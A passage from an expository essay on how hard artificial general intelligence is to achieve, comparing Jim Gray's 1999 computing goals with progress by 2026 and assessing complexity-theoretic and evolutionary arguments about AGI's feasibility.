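The two explanations make different predictions about machines that learn from examples. If skills are hard to reproduce because they are old, old skills should still be hard for these machines. If the obstacle is that people can't state the rules, learning should remove it wherever there are enough examples. Vision is a good test because it is hundreds of millions of years old. In 2015 a Microsoft program that had learned from a large set of labelled photographs had an error rate of 4.9% on a standard recognition test, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised for it. Machines learned to converse a few years later, after companies trained models on much of the public web.

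Robots still can't do household chores reliably, as either explanation would predict. Movement is an ancient skill, and examples of it are scarce because nobody has recorded the forces in people's hands on the scale that billions of people have written sentences on the web. Robots also practise slowly and break things.

Machines' progress in language before robotics doesn't decide between the explanations, because language is much younger than walking and also provides far more data to learn from. But vision counts against evolutionary age as a general measure of difficulty. Moravec's paradox describes the hand-written programs of his day very well, and robotics still fits it, but the order of difficulty isn't reversed for every skill. Counting to ten is easy for both people and machines, and P versus NP has been hard for both.

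### Four reasons for underestimating AI

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers keep repeating the mistakes of the 1960s because they share four false assumptions. She wrote it a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and some of the assumptions have held up better than others since then.

Mitchell first questioned the assumption that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell was right about Deep Blue, since nobody built a general system by improving a chess program. But her examples of supposed first steps also included GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Its successors write programs, translate and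 work on mathematics, so that step did lead to more general systems. Predicting text turned out to require many different abilities, although it had looked like a narrow task.

She also criticised the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Simon held this mistaken belief, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Expecting a machine that can prove theorems to be able to clear a table as well is the same mistake.

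Mitchell also criticized what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, names that overstate what a program does. If programmers call a routine UNDERSTAND, they may come to believe that it understands. She applied the same criticism to the names of tests. When a program beats people on a test called "reading comprehension", journalists report that machines read better than people, although the program may have passed by exploiting quirks in the questions. The warning is as useful as ever, and "AGI" itself is now the loosest name. But AI systems are harder to dismiss as good only at tests than they were in 2021, because people use them for real work all day.

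Finally, Mitchell questioned the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, which implies that software could have it without a body, emotions or a life among other people. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had gone further in 1988, when neural networks were becoming popular again. They argued that a network could learn from its own experience as people do only if it had human needs and emotions and a humanlike body that could be hurt. They thought researchers might just be giving neural networks "a deserved chance to fail".

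Language models are strong evidence against that claim, at least for work that people do in words. They have no bodies, yet they usually draw sensible conclusions about hot stoves and hurt feelings. They learned to do this from billions of sentences by people who had been burned or insulted, so the knowledge came from people with bodies, but somebody building such a machine doesn't have to give it one. Mitchell's doubt remains as strong as before for physical work.

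The optimists of the 1960s predicted dates that were too early. Several sceptics underestimated what was possible, including Bar-Hillel, who was certain that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, and the Dreyfus brothers, who doubted neural networks. The sceptics were good at explaining why the methods of their time would fail, but much worse at judging methods that nobody had tried at scale.

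### Twelve goals from 1999

These estimates cover only AI, so we can't use them to compare its difficulty with that of other problems. The comparison is easier when one person sets goals for AI and other parts of computing at the same time. Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, did this when he accepted the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), he proposed twelve long-range research goals, most with a test for success.

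In Gray's view, a good goal has five properties. People can understand it from a sentence or a paragraph. It is challenging: there is no obvious way to reach it, and often some people believe it's impossible. It would be useful to the general public. It has a simple test, and it has milestones, because small steps "are what keep the researchers going".

AGI is easy to understand, challenging and useful as a goal, but it has no agreed test, as the three competing bars show. Researchers have hundreds of milestones, but without an agreed end point nobody can say how close each one is to AGI. P versus NP has a clear end point but very few agreed milestones, and a proof that P ≠ NP would change little for most people. Building a quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 is a goal with both a clear test and agreed milestones. It is also easy to understand and challenging, but perhaps less useful, since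 the most obvious customers are intelligence agencies. These properties directly affect how hard the research is. For example, a team with milestones can tell within a year whether an idea is helping, while someone working on P versus NP may never find out.

Gray's goal for machine intelligence was to pass the Turing test by Turing's own standard, which was to fool the judge at least 30% of the time. In 1999 he thought chatbots were a long way from passing and wrote that "something quite different is needed", but he expected a machine to succeed within fifty years.

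### The Turing test in 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that a language model had passed the test. Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, then said which was the person. A judge guessing at random would mistake the program for the person half the time. The participants were students in one round and paid online volunteers in another.

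Jones and Bergen told some of the programs to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. With these instructions, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 reached 56%, which was not reliably different from chance. Without the instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 3.1 scored 38%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, also without them, scored 21%. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, scored 23%.

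GPT-4.5 would therefore have met Gray's bar even without the character. But thirty per cent is a low bar when the judge has five minutes and may be guessing. ELIZA missed it by only seven points, and nobody thinks ELIZA is intelligent. The character also helped GPT-4.5 by making it seem less knowledgeable and less eager to help, which is weak evidence of intelligence.

Some of these objections are older than the result, so they can't all be dismissed as moving the goalposts. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* describes that habit, in which people respond to advances in AI by redefining "real" intelligence as whatever only humans can do. But in 2003 the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum was already complaining that the test combines many different abilities into a single verdict. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, he wrote that a program might match Einstein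 at inventing physical theories and still fail because it handled ordinary language badly. Equally, a program that chats well may be unable to do physics.

### How the other goals turned out

There has been good progress toward Gray's goals for the senses. In 1999 speech recognition got about 95% of words right when the speaker used a good microphone and had trained the system on their voice. In 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported a system that got 5.9% of words wrong on recorded phone calls between strangers, matching professional transcribers. But when Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems in 2020, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Machines now also speak convincingly. In a 2025 study by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged cloned voices to be human almost as often as they did recordings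 of real people.

Gray named two goals after the Memex, an imaginary desk that the engineer Vannevar Bush described in 1945 as holding all its owner's books and papers. The personal version would record everything its owner sees and hears. Gray estimated that this would take about a terabyte a year with modest video, and a single disk can now hold thirty years of these recordings. The main obstacle is that people don't want to be recorded.

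The world version would answer questions about a large body of text, and summarise it, as precisely and quickly as a human expert. Gray called it "probably AI Complete", but also probably simpler than playing the imitation game as well as a human. The imitation game seems to have been the easier of the two. Mistakes are acceptable in five minutes of small talk, since people make them too, but a summary has to be right. Chatbots are far quicker than any expert, but they are often imprecise. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an evaluation of about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four AI assistants, in which journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

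For telepresence, Gray asked whether students who attend a class remotely learn as much as those in the room and have the same rapport with the teacher. Michael Kofoed and colleagues ran nearly this experiment at the US military academy at West Point in 2020, when the academy randomly assigned students to take an economics course online or in person. Online students' final grades were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. They also felt less connected to their teachers. The online classes used ordinary video calls, however, and better equipment might improve the results.

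The last goal on Gray's list was an automatic programmer, a computer that could replace a programming staff. A customer would describe an application, discuss a proposed design and a prototype with the computer, and get a better program than the staff would have written, in no more time. Gray reported that 45 years of research had made programmers perhaps ten times as productive, but he wanted a thousandfold gain. He thought this would take a new, far more powerful specification language, but the language turned out to be plain English. AI coding agents now discuss applications with users much as he described and produce working programs. They arguably pass his test for small programs, but companies still employ programmers on large ones to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for the result.

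| Goal | Gray's test | State in 1999, according to Gray | State by 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | A system grows a millionfold just by adding machines | Good for jobs that divide naturally, painful otherwise | Met for jobs that divide naturally | El Capitan, a US supercomputer, runs single calculations on 11 million processor cores |
| Turing test | Fool the judge 30% of the time | A long way off | Met | Jones and Bergen |
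| Speech to text | Hear as well as a native speaker | About 95% of words in good conditions | Met for clear speech, uneven across accents | Xiong and colleagues; Koenecke and colleagues |
| Text to speech | Speak as well as a native speaker | In use, but less studied than recognition | Nearly met | Lavan and colleagues |
| Vision | Recognise objects and behaviour as well as a person | Limited | Met for objects in photographs, less clear for behaviour | Microsoft's 2015 result |
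| Personal Memex | Record everything a person sees and hears, and find any item quickly | Feasible except for video | Feasible but little used | Gray's storage estimate and current disk sizes |
| World Memex | Answer and summarise like an expert | Search engines with little real analysis | Quick enough, not precise enough | European Broadcasting Union and BBC |
| Telepresence | Remote students learn as much, with equal rapport | Much worse than being there | Not met | Kofoed and colleagues |
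| Trouble-free system | One part-time administrator for millions of daily users | A substantial staff around the clock | Not met | The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 (below) |
| Secure system | Serves only authorised users, with proof | A rash of break-ins and viruses | Not met for whole systems | The seL4 proof (below) |
| Always up | Out of service for less than a second a century, with proof | 99.99% availability when well managed | Not met | Amazon's outage of 2025 (below) |
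| Automatic programmer | Replace a programming staff and get a better result in no more time | About a tenfold gain in 45 years | Arguably met for small programs, not for large ones | What coding agents do, and what companies still hire people for |

### The goals that proved harder than conversation

Three of the unmet goals are for computers to manage themselves, keep intruders out and stay running. These goals have no obvious connection to intelligence, and in 1999 they must have looked like ordinary engineering next to the Turing test. They remain unmet even though the test has since been passed.

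Gray noted that availability had risen from 90% in the 1950s to 99.99%, a gain of three nines in 45 years. He asked for five more, which would take until 2074 at fifteen years per nine. (He called the goal "8 9's", but eight nines allow about thirty seconds of failure in a century, and he asked for less than one.) Providers of some of today's best commercial services promise 99.999%, so the industry has gained about one nine since his lecture, which is slower than the earlier rate.

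In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted thousands of websites and apps for about fifteen hours. That exceeds Gray's allowance for five million years. Software that automatically managed the company's internet address records had left one record empty. Engineers had to repair it by hand, so the system also failed to meet the trouble-free goal.

There has been real progress on that goal. In 2014 the messaging service WhatsApp had around 450 million users and 32 engineers, not counting the staff of the company that hosted its servers. Gray had already observed that making personal devices simpler mostly moves the complexity to the servers behind them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to restart many of them one at a time.

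Gray wanted a proof of security, because a system that survives one team of hired attackers may still fall to the next. Researchers can now produce such proofs for small programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware works correctly. The proof took about twenty person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. A modern operating system has tens of millions of lines, and a proof about its code would not stop users from giving their passwords to a stranger on the phone.

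These goals are hard mainly because they allow no exceptions. A secure system has to withstand every attack, including those its designers never thought of. By contrast, a program passes the Turing test if it does well in most conversations, and speech recognition is useful even if it gets one word in twenty wrong. Complexity theorists make the same distinction between average cases and the worst case. Learning from examples has made machines very good at typical cases but offers few guarantees about the rest.

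Part of the gap may also exist because companies tried less hard, since customers pay much more readily for new features than for a sixth nine. That the goal is still unmet after 27 years shows it needed more effort than it got, but not how much more.

These goals are still unmet although machines can now pass the Turing test. That doesn't mean secure systems are harder to build than AGI, because the Turing test is far easier than any of the three bars for AGI. A machine that only matched people wouldn't automatically meet these goals, since people haven't met them.

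### One man's list

Gray chose these goals and set their thresholds himself, and the thresholds vary widely in difficulty. Most of the AI goals require a machine to be as good as a person. The reliability goals require something no person or organisation has ever achieved, and two of them also require a proof. If he had required 99.999% availability and a program that could fool an expert judge for a whole day, the ranking might have been reversed.

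Gray also favoured goals he could state clearly. He wanted to include a world full of small networked computers but couldn't find a specific goal for it. He left theory to earlier prize lectures, so P versus NP doesn't appear, and neither does a quantum computer. He left out robots because he considered them electrical and mechanical engineering. Leaving them out removes the part of human ability where machines have made the least progress and makes the AI goals look easier than HLMI would. Although Gray described the twelve goals as independent, he thought five of them needed machine intelligence. One advance, in learning from huge amounts of data, moved several of those five forward, so they hardly count as separate successes.

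Feigenbaum had spent his career on programs like Mycin, and his 2003 challenges were all about knowledge. Another expert would have chosen different ones. His first challenge was an alternative to the Turing test, in which a computer would imitate a member of the US National Academies in each of three fields of science, engineering or medicine, with another member of the academy as judge. It would pass if one of the three judges couldn't reliably tell it from their colleague. The second was to build large stores of knowledge by having machines read textbooks, with people supplying no more than a tenth of the content. The third was to extract an even larger store from the web.

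Training a language model on the web does something like this, but without the orderly store of symbols that Feigenbaum thought essential. Two of his three challenges were steps in a particular method, and they mattered much less once a different method worked. He also guessed that, if researchers took the problems seriously, a leading computing journal could publish results from an "ultraintelligent" computer in its hundredth-anniversary issue, around 2053. By such results he meant solutions no human had yet reached, and AI systems were producing some of those in mathematics by 2026.

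## Is learning human-level behaviour provably intractable?

Bar-Hillel and the Dreyfus brothers were wrong about methods that nobody had yet tried at scale. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to have a proof that covers every possible method, which would avoid that mistake. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they argue that no method can learn human-level behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" for a human mind.

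Van Rooij and colleagues treat the search for the right program as a computation, so they can ask how quickly the number of steps grows. People normally think of this search as a matter of research difficulty.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects pairs consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation is at most *n* bits long. Dr. Ingenia wants a program of at most *K* bits that behaves in a human-like way in new situations. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

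They set a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and a person might plausibly show ten of them in any given situation. A program that chose at random would be right 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set that people might show in situation *s*, the program *A* has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

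The fraction is the success rate of random choice, and ε(*n*) is the margin above it. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. A margin of 1/*n* is enough, so for situations of 10,000 bits the program need only be right 1.01% of the time. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

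Dr. Ingenia also has error-free data and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program must exist. The theorem holds even if that program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding it. They argue that because real engineers work under worse conditions, the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI.

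### Perfect or no better than chance

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program within that length, fast or slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true.

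These cases can be hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. If the labels come from a good cipher with a secret key, for example, a short program that contains the key predicts every label, but to anyone without the key the labels look like coin tosses. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, who showed that a problem of this kind is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

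Now suppose somebody had a quick method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*. With two possible behaviours, one of them right, chance is 50%.
2. Run the method on some samples to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, because the method may usually fail, and keep the program with the best score.
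5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

For example, suppose one attempt in a hundred produces a program that is right 51% of the time. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. On a million fresh samples, such a program will almost certainly score above 50.5%, and one that only guesses almost never will.

If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually find one that beats chance. If none exists, the definition allows programs at most a tiny advantage over chance. For strings of 10,000 bits, that advantage could be as small as one in 10³⁰, which no practical test would detect. Every step is quick, so a quick method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which would contradict Hirahara's result.

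The contradiction depends on the assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-complete problems. This is unproven and slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but most experts believe both, so it isn't the argument's main weakness.

### A proof without people in it

The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, and need not involve human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the theorem therefore does not apply to AGI. The reduction works only if the learning method can handle all such processes, and the appendix to the original paper does require it to learn "regardless of the distribution". Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on people. That method might fail completely on ciphers, in which case nobody could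 use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people who write letters mostly use real words.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", the collection of labelled photographs on which Microsoft's 2015 program narrowly beat a practised person. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the proof still works after the change, and would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify these photographs. It would also show that a program can't learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which takes only some addition.

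This objection defeats the theorem as a claim about AGI. The proof still shows that no quick method can learn everything that short, fast programs can do, but as Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The claim of a lower bound also fails, because although perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, the requirement to learn from any possible source may make it much harder.

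According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her paper imply that it matters that a computer must be able to sample the data efficiently, so the data can't be completely arbitrary. But this condition still allows ciphers and endless nonsense that nobody would write. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported a more cautious version of the claim from a talk by van Rooij: learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make additional assumptions, though, so even this version wouldn't show that they must fail.

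Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing AI systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard. That is hard to believe of language models. Llama 3.1 picks each piece of text from about 128,000 possibilities. If fifty of these could plausibly follow "The capital of France is", a random pick would be plausible about 0.04% of the time, while the model's pick is plausible nearly every time. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples that AI systems stop looking human when researchers test them rigorously. Language models do make mistakes that no person would make, but a system can make many of these and still do far better than chance.

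Strictly speaking, no such test could refute the theorem, because the theorem is about what happens as situations get longer without limit. For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to predict what engineers will manage in the next few decades. That depends on how many steps the task takes for situations of the length people deal with, and NP-hardness doesn't determine that number.

### Hard in the worst case

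Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logical formula hard because SAT, the general problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true, is NP-complete.

Suppose a host is deciding whom to invite to a party, with conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob must stay away or Carol must come". If every condition has two parts, this is a 2-SAT problem, which is easy to solve. The host can follow a chain of forced choices. If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, so Carol has to come, and so on. If the chain leads to a contradiction, the host tries inviting Ann instead, and if that also leads to one, no guest list works.

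When a condition has three parts, ruling one out still leaves a choice between the other two, and the general problem becomes NP-complete. The difficulty jumps in the same way when the host goes from two tables to three. But every 2-SAT formula is also a SAT formula, so the host can't tell whether this guest list is hard just from knowing that SAT is NP-complete.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the cases people care about may be much easier. Engineers checking chip designs use standard software to solve SAT formulas with millions of variables. The same software can fail on a random formula with a thousand variables and about 4.27 three-part conditions per variable. The chip formulas are easier despite their size because they have structure that the software can use.

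Training neural networks has faced a similar hardness result. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this is a worst-case result and doesn't make every practical case hard. It does show that a network may be able to represent the right answer without anybody having an efficient way to find it. Yet companies now train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. They make training easier by using much larger networks than the examples require and by accepting an imperfect fit.

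The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* lists several ways around NP-hardness, including approximating the answer, exploiting regularities in the particular case and avoiding the problem altogether. Exploiting regularities might help Dr. Ingenia, but approximation wouldn't, because the theorem already covers programs that barely beat chance.

Nobody has proved that human behaviour is one of the easy cases, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to. The success of language models is good evidence that much of it is learnable, but nobody knows whether all of it is.

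### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

Another way to study intelligence mathematically is to define the best possible agent and ask whether anyone could build it. Marcus Hutter did this in 2000 with AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible in an environment it doesn't know.

Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. If it has observed 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it assigns a high probability to a 1 next, because "keep alternating" is a shorter program than "alternate six times, then print only zeros". It then chooses the action with the highest total reward, averaged over all the programs by weight.

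No computer can do this exactly. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify every program that never finishes. Hutter described a computable version that only considers programs up to a fixed length *l* and runs each one for a fixed time *t*. But the computation needed for each action grows as *t* × 2ˡ, which is about 10³⁰¹ × *t* when *l* is 1,000 bits. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a much rougher approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man.

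AIXI's uncomputability therefore rules out building the ideal agent. It has little bearing on AGI, because people are also far from this ideal and don't consider every possible program before acting. A machine could fall as far short of AIXI as people do and still meet all three bars for AGI.

Even AIXI depends on its built-in assumptions. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language determines which explanations AIXI favours. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make it perform terribly. For example, the language might give short descriptions to worlds where any change of routine leads to permanent punishment. AIXI would then never change its routine, so it would never find out that it was wrong.

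### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

AIXI can't run, and in 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on how closely a short program can match it at prediction, which is one part of what AIXI does.

Legg studied predictors that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next bit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more.

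The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of a million bits must therefore fail on some sequence whose complexity is only slightly more than a million bits.

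Powerful predictors exist, but they can't be simple. Legg also showed that, for any fixed set of axioms, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor's power exceeds a certain level.

Legg's theorem rules out a short program that can learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity, but people can't do that either, because they can't predict the output of a good cipher. A long program also isn't necessarily hard to find. The program that trained Llama 3.1 was comparatively short, and most of the finished model's complexity came from its training text. Engineers no longer need a simple formula for general intelligence, though the theorem is a good reason to doubt that one exists.

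### What a sound proof would need

A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to start with a mathematical definition of that behaviour precise enough to exclude processes unrelated to people, and nobody has one. For AGI, the definition would also have to cover more than imitation, because a machine could meet any of the three bars without behaving like a person, as long as it did the work. A chess program, for example, can win with moves no human would consider.

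A proof might avoid having to define all of human behaviour by showing that one part of it is unlearnable. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, including encrypting messages. If the data contain only the messages and the encrypted results, a learner may have no quick way to predict one from the other.

Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. If the person uses a secret list of random numbers only once, nobody else can predict the result either, so a machine's failure would show nothing about its intelligence. If the data also include the person's working, or a computer program for the same cipher, the task may become easy. The proof would have to be about something worth learning that machines can't learn.

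It would also have to deal with the assumptions built into learning systems. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of seven of the eight possible three-bit strings. Two rules fit those labels and disagree about the eighth. If every rule is equally likely, no learner can do better than chance on that last string. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning. A learner can do better only by assuming that some rules are more likely than others, and it will do well if that assumption is accurate.

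Image recognition shows how much a good assumption can help. A photograph of 200 by 200 dots has 40,000 brightness values. A network layer that turns these into 40,000 new values needs 1.6 billion adjustable numbers if every pair of old and new values has its own. A convolutional network is designed on the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, so it can use one small detector across the whole picture, such as a three by three grid of nine adjustable numbers.

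A proof that AGI is unlearnable would therefore have to show that no set of assumptions is good enough, including those nobody has thought of. Proving P ≠ NP is hard for much the same reason.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that many of the best-known arguments against language models amount to claims that the models can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. He thinks that if anyone demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will probably come before a formal proof that such a system is possible. He also points out that physical processes have already produced people, so if producing them was computationally intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

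## What evolution says about the difficulty

The human brain has general intelligence, is made of ordinary matter, and runs on about twenty watts, so a physical object can do what AGI researchers want from a machine. Neither of the other two problems has such an example. Small quantum computers exist, but nobody has seen one, natural or artificial, that can break RSA-2048. Physicists who expect such a machine to work rely on theory and smaller experiments. P versus NP has an answer, but nothing in nature suggests that a proof exists, let alone one short enough for anybody to find.

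Human brains are an imperfect example of what the definitions require. No single person can do virtually every cognitive task as well as any human, but a large enough group can, and Davidson's definition allows a group of programs. HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers, so human workers can't show that this is possible. Arguing from brains to computers also assumes that thinking is a kind of computation, but even van Rooij and colleagues, who think the goal is out of reach, assume this.

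The existence of brains proves only that general intelligence is possible. The sun is proof that nuclear fusion releases energy, but engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and still have no commercial power station. An argument that general intelligence is not too hard to build has to consider how brains came to exist.

### Blind evolution and clever engineers

Natural selection produced human brains with no plan and no understanding of neurons. Engineers can plan and understand, so perhaps they should manage it too. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

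1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it isn't extremely hard for a process like evolution.
3. Engineers can do at least as well as evolution.
4. So engineers will probably build a machine with human-level intelligence before long.

Moravec compared AI to flight in 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the assumptions behind this argument.

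Premise 3 has some support. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution can only explore small changes to creatures that already survive, while engineers can throw a design away and start again. He therefore treats the evolutionary difficulty of a trait as an upper bound on its difficulty for people. But some things that evolution has produced are harder for people to make. For example, nobody has built a living cell from raw chemicals.

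Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs grounds other than evolution. Someone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution wouldn't need the evolutionary argument. The argument also doesn't justify the words "before long". Most of their paper, though, is about premise 2.

### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

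Bats and dolphins find their way by sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its existence is good evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve would still live on a planet where it did, because asking requires intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers exist only where certain events have happened. Guerzhoy allowed that something exponentially unlikely may have happened on Earth, and our existence alone can't rule that out.

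How much our own evolution tells us about the difficulty of intelligence depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Imagine two possible universes, each with a million planets that have life. Intelligence evolves on 100,000 of those planets in the easy universe and on exactly one in the hard universe. Suppose we think the two universes are equally likely before we consider our own existence.

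According to the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, here the civilisations. All 100,000 civilisations in the easy universe find that intelligence evolved on their planet, and so does the only civilisation in the hard universe. The observation is certain in both cases, so the odds between the two universes stay even.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, our existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. The easy universe has 100,000 times as many civilisations as the hard one, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely, with a probability of about 99.999%.

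If the hard case is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the self-indication assumption almost rules it out. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, somebody who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. The assumption's support for easy evolution has limits, because if intelligence were very easy to evolve, fewer civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours with no sign of aliens.

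I hesitate to rely on a principle that makes biology almost irrelevant. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. Its defenders accept this implication, but everyone else has to look for facts that our existence didn't guarantee, such as when intelligence evolved and what evolved besides us.

### Five locks in one hour

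In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people appeared about halfway through the sun's ten-billion-year life. A star's lifetime has no obvious connection with the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence, so the two are unlikely to be nearly the same. If evolution typically needed only a few million years, we would probably have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it typically needed trillions of years, almost every planet would run out of time, and on the few that succeeded, intelligence would have to appear within the star's lifetime, often late in it. Carter thought this was the likelier explanation, which would make intelligence very rare.

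Brandon Carter suggested that our ancestors had passed one or two hard steps, meaning necessary changes that would take longer on average than the time available. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people try to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Each person gets one hour in total, and we hear only about those who succeed. In those rare cases, the three hardest locks each took about the same time, typically a fifth to a third of an hour. A lock that took a million years on average would look the same, because we would hear only about people who opened it within the hour.

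The model predicts how much habitable time should remain after the last hard step. Each step has a small, roughly constant chance of happening in any given period, so the chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. On planets where all *n* steps happen in time, they divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, counting the gap after the last step. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, about a fifth of the total, which fits about four hard steps.

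The timing of our evolution doesn't fit a history with hundreds of hard steps. If there were seven, the chance of completing them as early as we did would be (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 22%. With twenty it would be about 1%, and with a hundred, one in three billion. So our ancestors can't have relied on rare luck at every stage, and ordinary evolution must have been enough between the few hard steps.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Successive steps are about 840 million years apart on average.

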